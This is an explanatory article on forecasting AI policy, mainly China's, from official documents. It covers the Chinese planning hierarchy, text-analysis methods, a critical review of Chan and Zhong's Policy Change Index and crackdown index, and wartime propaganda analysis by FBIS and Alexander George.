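# Forecasting national AI policy from government documents

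## What governments publish and how a forecast is made from it

Forecasting national AI policy from government documents means reading what a state publishes to estimate what it will later do about artificial intelligence. The documents include plans, speeches, legislative agendas, orders to officials and official newspapers. Some analysts read them closely, one at a time, while others use software to analyze hundreds of thousands of them. Much of the work concerns China, where the Communist Party settles most questions in private but publishes a lot, in a fairly regular order.

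The forecasts are made from an official corpus, a large, dated collection of texts from a government or ruling party. *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a corpus of 337,038 documents that China's central authorities issued between 1949 and March 2023. A forecaster wants such a collection to give advance notice of a policy shift, meaning a change in what a state requires, funds, permits or forbids, not just in what it says. Official statements and policy often change separately. A minister can give ten speeches on AI safety while no company has to do anything new, and a regulator can change the licensing of chatbots in a short notice that few people read.

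### Kinds of official text

Official texts differ most in how far they tie the state down.

Articles in Party newspapers don't commit the government to anything, but forecasters read *People's Daily*, the paper of the Party's Central Committee, because the leadership controls it and uses it to tell officials what matters. They look especially for new fixed official phrases (*tifa* in Chinese), and treat the adoption, alteration or disappearance of one as a sign of policy. In October 2026, for instance, People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) noted that the year's government work report had been the first to propose "a new form of the intelligent economy". Such claims need checking, because six months before that report, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) had already called for a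 "new pattern of smart economy and smart society". The State Council is China's cabinet, so a similar phrase was already official, and the work report mostly raised its rank.

Leaders' speeches show their priorities but usually don't include dates or spending figures. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, holds study sessions at which an outside expert leads a discussion. CSIS, a Washington think tank, treats these sessions as important signals of what senior leaders care about. Xi Jinping used an April 2025 session on AI to call for an "independent and controllable" ecosystem of AI hardware and software, according to the timeline in *Artificial Intelligence*, a periodically updated page from MERICS, a Berlin-based China institute. His call indicates the direction of policy, but not who will pay for it or by when.

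Multi-year plans commit governments to some targets more firmly than others. China's current five-year plan runs from 2026 to 2030, and EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, separates binding targets from indicative ones. The government promises to make particular bodies responsible for binding targets in public services, the environment and security, but promises only favourable conditions for indicative targets in industrial development. Most of the AI passages seem to fall under industrial development. The verbs also show how firm each commitment is. In one section on computing power, the government will "accelerate" national computing hubs, encourage state purchases of computing services, and conduct feasibility studies for very large clusters, which does not commit it to building them.

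Each March, the premier gives the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, a work report that sets priorities for the year. Legislative agendas list the laws the legislature plans to take up. NPC Observer (2023), a specialist site on the legislature, places the five-year legislative plan between a binding authority and a recommendation, but closer to binding. The plan for 2023 to 2028 has 79 top-priority projects in Category I and 51 lower-priority ones in Category II.

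A directive is an official text that tells lower levels of government or the public what to do. Sun and colleagues rank national laws highest, then administrative regulations, mostly from the State Council, then the rules of individual ministries. The issuer matters as much as the wording, because only some bodies can make binding rules. NPC Observer's *Amendments to China's "Statutory Constitution" of Lawmaking* (2023) lists these bodies as ministries and commissions, the central bank, the audit office, and agencies directly under the State Council that have regulatory authority. A 2023 bill adds others named in national law. Many lesser regulatory documents rank below these rules but can still impose fees, standards and certification. Wording helps to sort the documents. Brookings noted that one State Council circular relied on "must" where policy documents more typically use "should".

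Budgets and procurement notices are the documents closest to government action. Several Chinese local governments issue "compute vouchers" that subsidise AI developers' computing bills. An earlier edition of MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* put their value at 1 to 10 million yuan a year per organisation, covering on average 10 to 30 percent of a purchase. A tender goes further and names a buyer, a product and a deadline. But officials have already made the decision by the time a tender appears, so the texts that commit a state most firmly tend to give forecasters the least warning.

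### From Party recommendation to provincial plan

China's documents usually come in a known order, and since March 2026 a statute has set the first steps. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) explained that under the National Development Planning Law, the Party's Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the five-year plan, and the National People's Congress (NPC) reviews and approves it. NPC Observer's *Chinese Legislature Revokes Landmark 1985 Delegation of Economic Lawmaking Power* (2026) calls the law the first Chinese statute to assign detailed roles to Party documents and institutions. For the current plan, the Central Committee adopted its *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) on October 23, 2025 and published them five days later. The NPC approved the plan on March 12, 2026.

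State Council documents then turn broad aims into tasks, ministries write versions for their own sectors, and provinces write versions for their own territory. AI policy followed this order less closely. The State Council released its "AI+" opinions, which promote the use of AI across the economy, on August 26, 2025, two months before the Party's recommendations and more than six months before the five-year plan. The opinions went to every provincial government and ministry and set a target of more than 70 percent penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

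The ministries published their plans at very different speeds. The National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025) appeared online on September 8, thirteen days after the State Council's text. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT, 2026) posted the equivalent opinions for manufacturing on January 7, 2026, after finalising them on December 25. ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) reported that a plan for software was released on October 20, 2026, one day after a State Council meeting on the same theme. A one-day gap is too short to be useful for forecasting, and the ministry had presumably been drafting the plan for months.

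Those gaps between finalising and posting matter when testing a method on past cases. Outsiders could not have read the manufacturing opinions on December 25, so a test that treats them as available that day uses information from the future, a fault known as leakage.

Provinces are the last to publish plans, and many do. The five-year plan requires them to submit their own plans to the central planning authorities for alignment. In August 2026 Chongqing also issued a separate five-year plan for AI, as 证券日报 (the Securities Daily) reported in *多地发布“十五五”专项规划 重点发力“人工智能+”行动* (2026). Provinces also followed the national AI plan of 2017 with plans of their own. MERICS found that by mid-April 2018, 18 provinces and municipalities had AI plans, and that their combined targets far exceeded the national ones in the Made in China 2025 programme. Such plans are good evidence that provinces have taken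 up the central government's priorities, but weaker evidence that any one province will meet its target.

The United States and Britain have no five-year plan for the whole economy. The closest American equivalent for AI is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The president also sets out intentions in the State of the Union address and a budget request, and instructs agencies by executive order. Agencies list the rules they are preparing in a twice-yearly Unified Agenda and publish drafts and final versions in the Federal Register. Congress writes the laws and decides spending, and can ignore the president's proposals on both. In Britain, the King's Speech lists the bills ministers intend to introduce. White papers and consultations usually precede major legislation, and the Budget and spending reviews allocate funds. The government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025.

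### The terms of a forecast

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the event it is used to predict. Lead time is the interval between a signal in the text and the policy shift that analysts predict from it. For example, the premier proposed the "AI+" initiative in the March 2024 work report, and the State Council issued its opinions on the initiative in August 2025, so the lead time was seventeen months.

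A false alarm is a signal that is not followed by a policy shift before a set deadline. Without a deadline, an analyst could always say the shift hasn't happened yet and never record a false alarm.

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. According to NPC Observer, the previous two legislatures completed, on average, about 75 percent of their Category I projects and 25 percent of their Category II projects. A forecaster who knows only a bill's category can start from those figures. "Completed" means that legislators reviewed a bill, whether or not they passed it, so the passage rate can only be the same or lower.

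### Turning text into data

The simplest method is to list terms and have a program count them by document and date. 经济参考报 (the Economic Information Daily), in *差异化布局 AI发展“一盘棋”初具雏形* (2026), found "artificial intelligence" more than 1,370 times in China's 31 provincial five-year plans. Every plan used the term, about 44 times on average, and Guangxi's used it 188 times. Yet the newspaper's sources put Guangxi among the provinces trying to catch up, well behind Beijing and Shanghai, so the count is a better measure of emphasis than of strength. Counting neighbouring words helps a little. Another edition of MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* noted that "security" and "supervision" appear in the documents that mention AI, which suggests regulation as well as promotion.

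Topic models sort documents by subject without being given a list of terms. *Natural Language Processing for Policymaking* (Jin and Mihalcea, 2023) describes the most common one, latent Dirichlet allocation. It treats each topic as a mixture of words and each document as a mixture of topics, then finds the mixtures that best fit the words in the documents. A ministry notice might be 70 percent manufacturing and 30 percent data protection. The program produces only clusters of words. A person has to name them and often has to choose how many there should be.

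A vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text. A neural network learns to assign the numbers so that texts with similar wording or meaning get similar lists. The analyst can then measure how close two texts are, commonly by the cosine of the angle between their vectors *a* and *b*, which is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|). A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way. If this year's work report is unusually far from last year's, something in it has changed, but the analyst can't tell what from the number alone.

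To train a classifier, people label a sample by hand, a model learns to imitate the labels, and researchers test it on examples they held back. Sun and colleagues had three trained coders label some 6,000 paragraphs of Chinese directives, in categories that ranged from prohibition to pressure to act. They then tested GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, on a coarse version of the task, which was to distinguish instructions to act from prohibitions and from neutral text. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two labellers after removing the agreement expected by chance, with 1 as a perfect score. The model scored 0.618 with written instructions alone and 0.841 after training on the labelled paragraphs. Current models may need less help.

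Finally, an analyst can have a language model read each document and record its issuer, date, addressee, obligation, deadline and penalty in a form. The result looks like an entry in a policy database, and such entries can contain errors whether a person or a model fills them in. Digital Policy Alert's *State Council released opinions on deepening implementation of Artificial Intelligence Plus Action* (2025) correctly records the "AI+" opinions as a national, executive measure adopted on August 26, 2025. But it files them under "Design and testing standards", even though they set out a ten-year programme to spread AI through the economy. Anyone using that field to count new technical standards would include them by mistake.

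### From 9 percent to a forecast

MERICS reported that in 2024, 9 percent of all Chinese party and state documents mentioned "artificial intelligence", and that the share had risen consistently since 2015. These figures alone are not yet a forecast of policy.

A forecast needs a specific event and a date range so that it can turn out true or false, as in "A national body will publish final, binding AI rules for companies between January 1 and December 31, 2025." A claim like "China will regulate AI more" is too vague for anyone to show that it was wrong. An analyst can compute the 2024 share only once 2024 is over, so the forecast has to cover the following year.

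The analyst next chooses a threshold, which determines when the share counts as a signal. If any rise from the previous year counts, there has been a signal almost every year since 2015, because the share has risen consistently. Such a signal can't distinguish years with new rules from years without them. A stricter threshold, such as a rise of two percentage points, might. The analyst has to set the threshold before looking at the outcomes.

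The record of past signals starts with a base rate. MERICS's timeline shows China issuing final AI rules in December 2021 (recommendation algorithms), November 2022 (synthetic content) and July 2023 (generative AI), and none in 2024 or 2025. That is three years out of five, or 60 percent. But the timeline leaves out the measures on labelling AI-generated content that Chinese regulators issued in March 2025. Including them raises the rate to 80 percent, so the base rate shifts by 20 percentage points depending on what counts as a final rule. If the two-point jump had occurred before three of those five years and rules had followed twice, the signal would have a hit rate of 67 percent, with one false alarm in three cases. With a base rate of 60 or 80 percent, that would be very little evidence that the signal helps predict new rules.

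The analyst can state a probability only after all these steps. Others can later check such forecasts with a measure such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. Another problem is that mentions of AI may rise because a government has already acted.

### Three views

People who work with these documents disagree about how well they can be used to forecast policy. Some think software can detect a coming shift, because a government has to prepare its officials and its public before it changes course, and software can pick up the change in language across more text than anyone could read. Others trust only expert readers, who know which phrases are routine and which official had to approve them. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, commenting in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* on four translated documents by experts close to the Chinese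 state, judged that they help show which specific AI policies to expect in the foreseeable future. Sceptics answer that official text often misleads, because much of it is signalling, published for its effect on an audience whether or not it describes what the state will do.

Much of the disagreement is about empirical questions. Does the language change before the policy does, and early enough to be useful? Can a program, or a person reading a translation, tell a change in obligations from a change in wording? How often do governments carry out what they announce? Do forecasting methods that analysts built for China work in a country where an election can replace the government halfway through its plan?

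## The Policy Change Index and the case for machine reading

The Policy Change Index is a quarterly number that is supposed to jump before China's government changes course. Two economists, Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong, compute it from the text of *People's Daily* and the page on which each article appeared. They presented it in *Reading China* (2018) as a leading indicator covering every quarter from 1951 on, and their 2019 update runs to the first quarter of that year. Nobody has to read Chinese to calculate it. If it works, software can detect a policy shift before it happens.

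### Why the newspaper should change first

Newspapers in countries with a free press mostly report what has already happened, while communist parties have used theirs to shape public opinion. Chan and Zhong, in *The “Value” of Propaganda*, quote Lenin's wish to make the press "a serious organ for the economic education of the mass of the population". Stalin added that this education should convince people that the Party's policy was sound, so that they would follow its lead. China copied the Soviet model, and in 2016 Xi Jinping told the main state news organisations that Party media must speak for the Party's will. A government that needs millions of people to cooperate with a new policy has a reason to start persuading them early. On this view, even a newspaper that reports events unreliably can be a good guide to what its owners intend.

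The Party also controls *People's Daily* unusually tightly. Top officials dictate subjects to the editors and set limits on them. Leaders also correct drafts, and the general secretary has to approve the most important editorials. In 1957 the editor-in-chief, Deng Tuo, chose not to promote some of Mao's speeches, and Mao removed him. Chan and Zhong also argue that it would be strange for the Party to spend so much on propaganda that didn't work. Its Publicity Department had a budget of 2.54 billion yuan (about $400 million) in 2015.

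The best historical example for the Policy Change Index is the start of China's economic reforms. In February 1977 *People's Daily* pledged to uphold whatever decisions Mao had made. In May 1978 it published an article titled "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth", which implied that Mao's word was no longer final. The reform programme began that December, so anyone who understood the article had seven months' notice.

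Chan and Zhong compare their index to the yield curve, which plots interest rates on short-term and long-term bonds. Many economists treat an inverted curve, with short-term rates above long-term ones, as a warning of recession, without needing to agree on what causes recessions. Chan and Zhong likewise use their index without trying to explain why governments change policy.

### From page numbers to an index

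Chan and Zhong automate this by training a classifier on a label that every article already has, its page number. Having experts label thousands of articles by policy and priority would be expensive, and the classifier would reflect the experts' opinions about Chinese politics. If editors put what matters most on the front page, a model that can predict the front page must have learned the leadership's priorities, even though nobody has written them down. When those priorities change, its predictions should become less accurate.

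The Policy Change Index draws on 1,910,989 People's Daily articles from May 1946 to March 2019, of which 226,313, or 11.8 percent, appeared on the front page. That share fell as the newspaper published more articles, from 52 percent in one quarter of 1946 to 5.8 percent in one quarter of 2010.

For each quarter, Chan and Zhong train a neural network on articles from the previous five years. They use 60 percent of the articles for training and 20 percent for choosing the model's settings, and hold back the remaining 20 percent as a test. The network turns each word into a vector and processes the vectors in order. It combines the result with a few facts about the article, such as its length, whether it ran on a weekend and how many other articles ran that day. It then predicts whether the article was on the front page. Chan and Zhong score these predictions on the held-back articles, and then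 on all the articles from the quarter after the five-year window. Then they move the window forward by one quarter and start again.

They can't use simple accuracy as the score. A program that always answered "not on the front page" would be right about 88 percent of the time and would have learned nothing. They use the F1 score, which balances false positives against missed cases. It combines precision, the share of articles the model assigned to the front page that were really there, with recall, the share of real front-page articles that the model found:

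F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a program that never picks a front-page article gets 0. The index for a quarter is the absolute difference between two F1 scores:

Policy Change Index = |F1 inside the five-year window − F1 in the next quarter|

Suppose the held-back test has 1,000 articles, 120 of them from the front page. The model labels 80 as front-page, and 70 of those labels are right. Precision is 70/80, or 0.875, recall is 70/120, or 0.583, and F1 is 0.70. The next quarter has the same numbers of articles and front-page labels, but only 50 of the labels are right. Precision falls to 0.625, recall to 0.417 and F1 to 0.50. The index for that quarter is the difference between the two F1 scores, 0.20. If 69 labels had been right, the index would have been 0.01, which Chan and Zhong would take as a sign of stable policy.

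Because the index uses the absolute value of the difference, it also jumps when the model suddenly performs better, as happened in 1993.

### Working out what a spike is about

The index doesn't show which policy is changing. To find out, Chan and Zhong go back to the articles that the model got wrong.

The 2004 spike is the simpler case. For the previous five years the leadership had pursued market reform fairly consistently, and the model had learned to predict the front page well. In the first quarter of 2004 its score dropped. Chan and Zhong looked at front-page articles that the model had predicted would be on inside pages, and compared their topics with those of the same kind of error in the previous five years. The 2004 errors were concentrated in articles about support for rural areas and state-owned companies, the social safety net, and government accountability. In October 2005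 Hu Jintao's government launched a set of social policies under the slogan "Socialist Harmonious Society", and market reform slowed.

The score rose in 1993. Reformers and conservatives in the leadership had been fighting since before the Tiananmen protests of 1989, so pro-market articles made the front page only some of the time, and a model that predicted they would appear there was often wrong. In the first quarter of 1993 they began to appear there regularly, and the same predictions became more accurate. Chan and Zhong sampled 75 articles from 1988 to 1992 that the model had wrongly placed on the front page and 75 that it had placed there correctly. They sorted both sets into topics and checked which topics had a much lower error rate in early 1993. These included reform of state-owned companies, private business and market-building. The government announced a broad reform programme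 along those lines that November.

The method can detect when policy changed without anyone reading Chinese, but someone has to read the articles to work out what changed. Chan and Zhong sorted the articles using their own judgement, years later, when they already knew what China had done in 1993 and 2005. With 75 articles spread over several topics, moving a few from one topic to another could also change the results.

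### Hits and misses

Chan and Zhong count four clear successes. The index jumped months before the Great Leap Forward in 1958, the reform programme of 1978, the faster reforms of 1993 and the slowdown that followed the 2004 spike.

They also report failures. The index gave no advance warning of the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and they attribute this to Mao having planned it in secret. Their introduction lists 1966 among the events that the index picked up, but their results section counts it as a miss. The index also didn't anticipate the four-trillion-yuan stimulus of 2008, a response to a financial crisis that the government hadn't foreseen. It never registered the crackdown of 1989 or the three-year pause in reform that followed, because the newspaper barely mentioned them. On June 4, 1989, the newspaper ran a single article on the suppression of the protests, just over a hundred words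 long.

These explanations are reasonable and follow from the theory, but they mean the index can only be expected to work for policies that a government plans in advance and wants to publicise. When the index is flat, a forecaster can't tell whether no policy change is coming or the government is keeping quiet about one.

The 1993 success is also weaker than it first appears. According to Chan and Zhong's own chronology, the Party endorsed the slogan "Socialist Market Economy" in October 1992, after Deng Xiaoping toured the south earlier that year to promote reform. The index jumped the following quarter. That was before the detailed programme of November 1993, but anyone following the news already knew the direction of policy.

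The 2004 spike is more convincing, because it came before Hu first used the "Harmonious Society" slogan in September 2004. Its lead time is harder to determine. Chan and Zhong put it at five quarters in *The “Value” of Propaganda*, but the slogan came two quarters after the first quarter of 2004, and October 2005, the date in their list of events, came seven quarters after it.

### Were there really no false alarms?

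Chan and Zhong write that the index "has not made major false alarms so far". They don't specify how high the index must go to count as a spike or how soon a policy shift must follow, so a reader can't check this claim. They took their events from well-known histories of the Chinese economy, which is better than choosing their own. But historians decide what was a turning point long afterwards, and something important usually happens in China within a year or two of any date.

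The 2013 spike shows how easy the test can be to pass, because it is hard to think of an economic policy that would have counted against the index. In April of that year the leadership ordered officials to fight Western ideas such as constitutional democracy and free-market economics, and in November it called for renewed market reform. Chan and Zhong say the spike reflected both, because Xi's agenda had conflicting aims.

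Luck would be a poor explanation for the index's four hits if they were its only spikes. Suppose a spike succeeds when an event follows within seven quarters, as in the 2004 case. The chronology lists twelve events in the period the index covers, and 79 of the 273 quarters fall within that window before an event. A spike at a random date would then succeed 29 percent of the time, and four random spikes would all succeed less than 1 percent of the time. But without a threshold for what counts as a spike, nobody can say how many there were. The index also rose in early 2018 and early 2019, but Chan and Zhong leave those two spikes out of the test because the histories don't reach that far. Those were the only spikes whose outcomes they couldn't have known when they designed the index.

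Two other choices make the historical record look better than a real-time forecaster's would have been. Chan and Zhong chose a five-year window after trying several lengths, although they report that two-year and ten-year windows give similar spikes. They also took their word vectors from a model trained on *People's Daily* from 1946 to 2017, so the network for the 1960s used meanings that some words acquired decades later. They acknowledge this leakage, but accepted it because vectors based only on earlier text would have been worse. It isn't obvious that the leakage would create false successes, since both F1 scores rely on the same vectors, but nobody could have computed the 1978 index from the text available in 1978.

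Changes in the newspaper itself can also move the index. At times *People's Daily* has printed weather forecasts or quotations from Mao on its front page. Outsiders would find it hard to check how much this matters because, although the code is public, Chan and Zhong say they can't release the newspaper data. Anyone who wants to rerun the analysis has to obtain nearly two million articles first.

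### The trade talks of 2019

A forecast published before the outcome is much better evidence than a fit to past events. The clearest such forecast concerns the trade talks between the United States and China. American negotiators wanted China to buy more American goods and to make structural changes, such as cutting subsidies, protecting intellectual property and ending pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology.

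In an article republished by WITA, a trade association in Washington, the index's developers predicted early in 2019 that China would not make the structural changes. They argued that China could easily buy more, but that the government would first have to use state media to justify deeper reforms, and *People's Daily* showed no sign of that. Chan and Zhong repeated the forecast in *Will China Fold on Structural Issues?* in March. They pointed out that the index had jumped in early 2018, when nationalist themes moved to the front page, and had not jumped again since. A turn towards concessions, they said, would have caused another spike.

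Chan and Zhong's next update showed another spike, for the first quarter of 2019. They examined the misclassified articles, found more support for state industry and more nationalism, and kept the forecast. Their reading of the articles was sensible, but they had now taken both a stable index and a spike as support for the same forecast, which suggests that the forecast depended mostly on how they interpreted the articles.

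At first, events matched the prediction. On May 9, 2019, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) raised tariffs, citing a lack of progress and China's retreat from earlier commitments. *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*, a March 2024 Mercatus Center brief by Zhong, counts this breakdown in talks as a success for the index and ends its account there. The talks later resumed, and the two governments signed the Phase One agreement on January 15, 2020.

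The forecast was partly right when judged against that agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Signs Phase One Trade Deal with China* found that the two sides had left most core disputes, including subsidies and industrial policy, to later talks, as Chan and Zhong had expected. But China made written commitments on two issues they had named. About a quarter of the agreement dealt with intellectual property, and two pages covered technology transfer, including a promise not to force it. Former US negotiators thought many of the intellectual property terms reflected steps China had already taken.

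Whether this counts as a structural concession depends on whether signing the agreement is enough. In October 2025, USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* still described the agreement as having required "structural changes", but said China appeared not to have kept its commitments, including those on intellectual property and forced technology transfer. *Reading China* forecast that China was unlikely to make a "credible commitment" to major changes, which looks right. The looser forecast that China wouldn't back down on these issues is harder to score. China also fell short on purchases, supposedly the easy part. By USTR's figures, it missed its commitments of more than $535 billion by over $217 billion, or about 41 percent.

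Even a fully correct forecast would be weak evidence that the index works, because predicting no change was the safe choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2025) notes that the American government and industry had already spent 15 years trying to resolve these complaints, and that Chinese officials were mostly unwilling to address them. Someone who knew only that history could have made the same prediction. Chan and Zhong still deserve credit for disagreeing with the optimists of early 2019.

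Zhong's brief claims another success for 2020, when *People's Daily* began to stress China's military power. A few months later, Chinese jets were crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait and Chinese troops were confronting Indian troops. The brief gives neither the quarter nor the index value for that signal, so the claim is difficult to check.

### Hong Kong and the crackdown index

In June 2019 large protests began in Hong Kong against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Many people wondered whether Beijing would send in the army. The quarterly index wasn't suitable for such a near-term question, according to a notice on the project's GitHub page, so Chan and Zhong built a daily one.

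*Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns* (Chan and Zhong, 2020) uses 155 *People's Daily* articles about the Tiananmen protests, published between April 26 and June 4, 1989. The newspaper's tone hardened over those weeks, and the students it called "demonstrators" in April were "rioters" by the end of May. Chan and Zhong trained a network to predict each sentence's publication date, assuming that a later date meant a harsher line. They then ran it on 314 articles about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. They averaged the latest predicted sentence dates within each article, then the latest article dates for each day. This gives each day an equivalent date in 1989, and the closer that date is to June 4, the closer Hong Kong is supposed to be to a crackdown.

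On August 3, 2019, the index stood at May 10, 1989. Two days later it jumped to May 26, nine days before the June 4 crackdown. It fell to May 8 in October, after the United States and China announced progress on trade, and returned to May 26 in mid-November. Chan and Zhong say that the index stayed "well within three weeks" of June 4 throughout, but their own figures contradict this, since May 8 is almost four weeks before June 4. A jump of more than two weeks in two days also makes it hard to treat the index as a countdown.

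The researchers had no second Tiananmen crackdown on which to test the method, but they did try it on Hong Kong's smaller protests of 2014, which ended without military action. The index never passed May 17 in the 1989 timeline and drifted down to May 5, which is at least consistent with the outcome. For 2019, they showed that the peaks coincided with anti-riot drills near the border and other unusual moves by the Chinese military. That suggests the index measured tension, but it gave no warning of the drills because it peaked on the same day.

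The army never cleared Hong Kong's streets. Beijing instead imposed a national security law in mid-2020. Hui (2020), in *Crackdown*, used the phrase "Tiananmen 2.0" for what Hong Kong faced, while the title of Lai (2023), *Authoritarian Crackdown Without Bloodshed*, makes the difference from 1989 plain. There was no crackdown if only a military assault counts, and the index never reached June 4. The security law may also count as a crackdown, but the index had no way to represent one of that kind. *Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns*, a set of conference slides by Chan and Zhong (2021), lists the method's two assumptions as a well-formed precedent and a government that is following the same playbook, but Beijing used a different playbook in Hong Kong. Chan and Zhong also never said what level of the index would amount to a prediction, so nobody can score the index as right or wrong.

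### Does the index say anything about AI?

The project has since used *People's Daily* to estimate the severity of COVID-19 in China, with the 2003 SARS epidemic as the benchmark, according to the Policy Change Index home page. The last update extended the estimates to September 2020. This version measured an outbreak already under way, so it wasn't a policy forecast. A newer version uses large language models to track how close 28 senior politicians are to Xi. *All the Chinese President's Men*, the Policy Change Index newsletter that introduced it, reported that the score of Qin Gang, then foreign minister, began to fall in late June 2023, weeks before rumours of his removal. But Qin made his last public appearance on June 25, so the score may only have reflected his absence.

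Updates to the main index seem to have stopped. The newsletter gave a reading for the second quarter of 2024, and Ecosyste.ms' *Policy Change Index for China (PCI-China)*, a record of the code's history, shows the last change on October 4, 2024, which may have been a routine third-quarter update. There is no sign of a reading for 2025 or 2026.

None of the spikes that Chan and Zhong have interpreted was specifically about AI. The first big test would have been July 2017, when China published its national AI plan, which began a period of ambitious goals and minimal regulation, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). *Reading China* mentions no spike that year. The closest match is early 2018, more than five months after the plan was published, when science and technology were among the topics that unexpectedly moved to the front page.

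The "AI+" initiative is a more recent test, because seventeen months passed between the premier's proposal and the State Council's opinions. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* called those opinions China's most comprehensive blueprint yet for developing and deploying AI at home. In the second quarter of 2024, just after the proposal, the index was close to its all-time low and showed no sign of a major change, so the premier's report was more informative than the index.

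This is partly because the index responds to the whole front page, and AI takes up little of it. In the worked example above, suppose that five of the 70 front-page articles the model would have predicted correctly were replaced by five about AI that it failed to predict. F1 would fall from 0.70 to 0.67, and the index would be 0.03, compared with 0.20 for the large shift. If a government started putting AI on the front page every few weeks, the index would hardly move. Chan and Zhong could build a version that covers only articles about AI, much as they did for protests, but the extensions they have listed are for other authoritarian countries, a border war with India and policy towards Taiwan.

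## Expert reading, from wartime broadcasts to China's AI documents

Expert readers of official text consider things the Policy Change Index leaves out, such as who issued a statement, its intended audience and which set formula it contains. A formula's meaning depends partly on what officials did the last time they used it, so a reader who knows that history may learn more from one editorial than from a hundred news reports on the same subject. Intelligence analysts have worked this way since the Second World War. Much of the evidence for their skill is anecdotal, but Alexander George, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, checked one group's conclusions against captured German records.

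### Listening to enemy radio

That group worked for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the regulator of American radio, which began monitoring foreign broadcasts in 1941. Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945* quotes the group's first analytic report, from December 6 of that year. The analysts wrote that Radio Tokyo had become more hostile and, unlike in earlier periods of tension, was making no appeals for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. The quoted passage gives no target or date, so it warned of worsening relations but did not forecast an attack. A simple count of hostile words would have missed the absence of peace appeals, which the analysts noticed because they knew how the station had behaved in earlier crises.

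Some of the analysts started by counting. Harold Graves, who helped organise the service, had previously run a monitoring project at Princeton University. He didn't know how to analyse propaganda until someone told him a scientific analyst should classify and quantify it. FBIS's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memo from the intelligence service that grew out of the FCC's, reports that analysts soon found they could recognise patterns without counting. They thought the methods of Harold Lasswell, a pioneer of quantitative content analysis, simplified too much and took too long for their deadlines. They also abandoned a complex coding system that the psychologist Jerome Bruner had helped develop. Hans Speier, the German refugee who headed the German section, had them sort commentary by the authority of its source instead.

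The FCC analysts also compared what a government told different audiences. The CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of George's 1959 book about them, calls this very useful for drawing inferences. Analysts typically look for small differences in wording, which a total for all broadcasts would hide.

### Working backwards from a broadcast

George's *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1955) examined how the FCC analysts tried to work out an opponent's next moves from its propaganda. His later book sets out the chain of causes behind a broadcast. Leaders assess their situation, form expectations and choose a policy. They then decide what their propaganda should achieve, and propagandists choose techniques and write the text. The analyst has only the text and has to reason backwards, first to the purpose of the broadcast and then to what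 the leaders must expect or intend if that was its purpose.

Graves gave Congress an everyday example in 1944. A boy comes home from a fight, and when his parents ask who won, he says the other boy didn't fight fair, so they know he lost. Graves said that German broadcasts about enemy atrocities might likewise mean the war was going badly for Germany. FBIS pointed out that the congressmen already knew how boys talk about fights, but had no reason to accept the inference about German radio unless someone showed them earlier cases in which atrocity stories had followed defeats. Analysts therefore need a large, well-organised file of past statements, and their conclusions can look like guesses to anyone who hasn't seen it.

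George argued that propaganda can reveal plans even though its writers know foreign governments are listening, because it has to prepare people for real policies. Even a misleading broadcast therefore can't be completely disconnected from what leaders intend. The reasoning behind the Policy Change Index is similar. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a US Army thesis on the history of the field, notes that George built this assumption around totalitarian governments, first Nazi Germany and later the Soviet Union.

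### Two wartime cases

The cleverest use of this reasoning came in 1943, when Nazi propagandists were promising retaliation against Britain. British analysts assumed that the propagandists wouldn't deliberately mislead the German public about an increase in German power, presumably because people would notice when nothing happened. The analysts concluded that Germany really did have some kind of new weapon. In 1944 Germany began firing the V-weapons, which were flying bombs and rockets, at Britain.

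They then tried to work out when Germany would use it. According to the CIA review, they reasoned that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would avoid promising retaliation too long before he could deliver it, and would allow himself three months at most. If he made a firm promise in November, for example, German leaders probably expected to strike by February. The method estimated only when the leaders expected to strike, so technical problems or Allied bombing could still make the date wrong.

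American analysts interpreted the V-weapon propaganda less well than British analysts did. Both teams were experienced, so training and method don't guarantee that two readers will reach the same conclusion.

The Americans also failed to work out what Germany was expecting before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. Nobody had told them to look for German concern about North Africa, though the British analysts seem to have been told to. The Americans kept looking for signs that Germany expected an attack across the English Channel or in northern Europe. Software that processed every broadcast the same way might have avoided this mistake, because it wouldn't have needed to guess where the landings would be.

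George also recognised that even a skilled analyst cannot foresee every surprise from propaganda, because a government may skip the usual preparation of the public to avoid warning the enemy. The Policy Change Index has the same limitation, as its failure to anticipate the Cultural Revolution showed.

### What George's score covers

George checked the American analysts' inferences against captured German documents, especially Goebbels's diaries, and found that 81 percent of the inferences were accurate, according to FBIS. The analysts had recorded their inferences before they could have seen those documents, so this was a better test than most claims about reading official text have had.

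The score is less impressive as evidence about forecasting because it covers only the inferences that George could check. If an analyst inferred that Hitler expected an invasion in the spring, and no surviving document showed what Hitler expected, George couldn't mark the inference right or wrong. There is no way to know whether the analysts did as well on the inferences he couldn't check.

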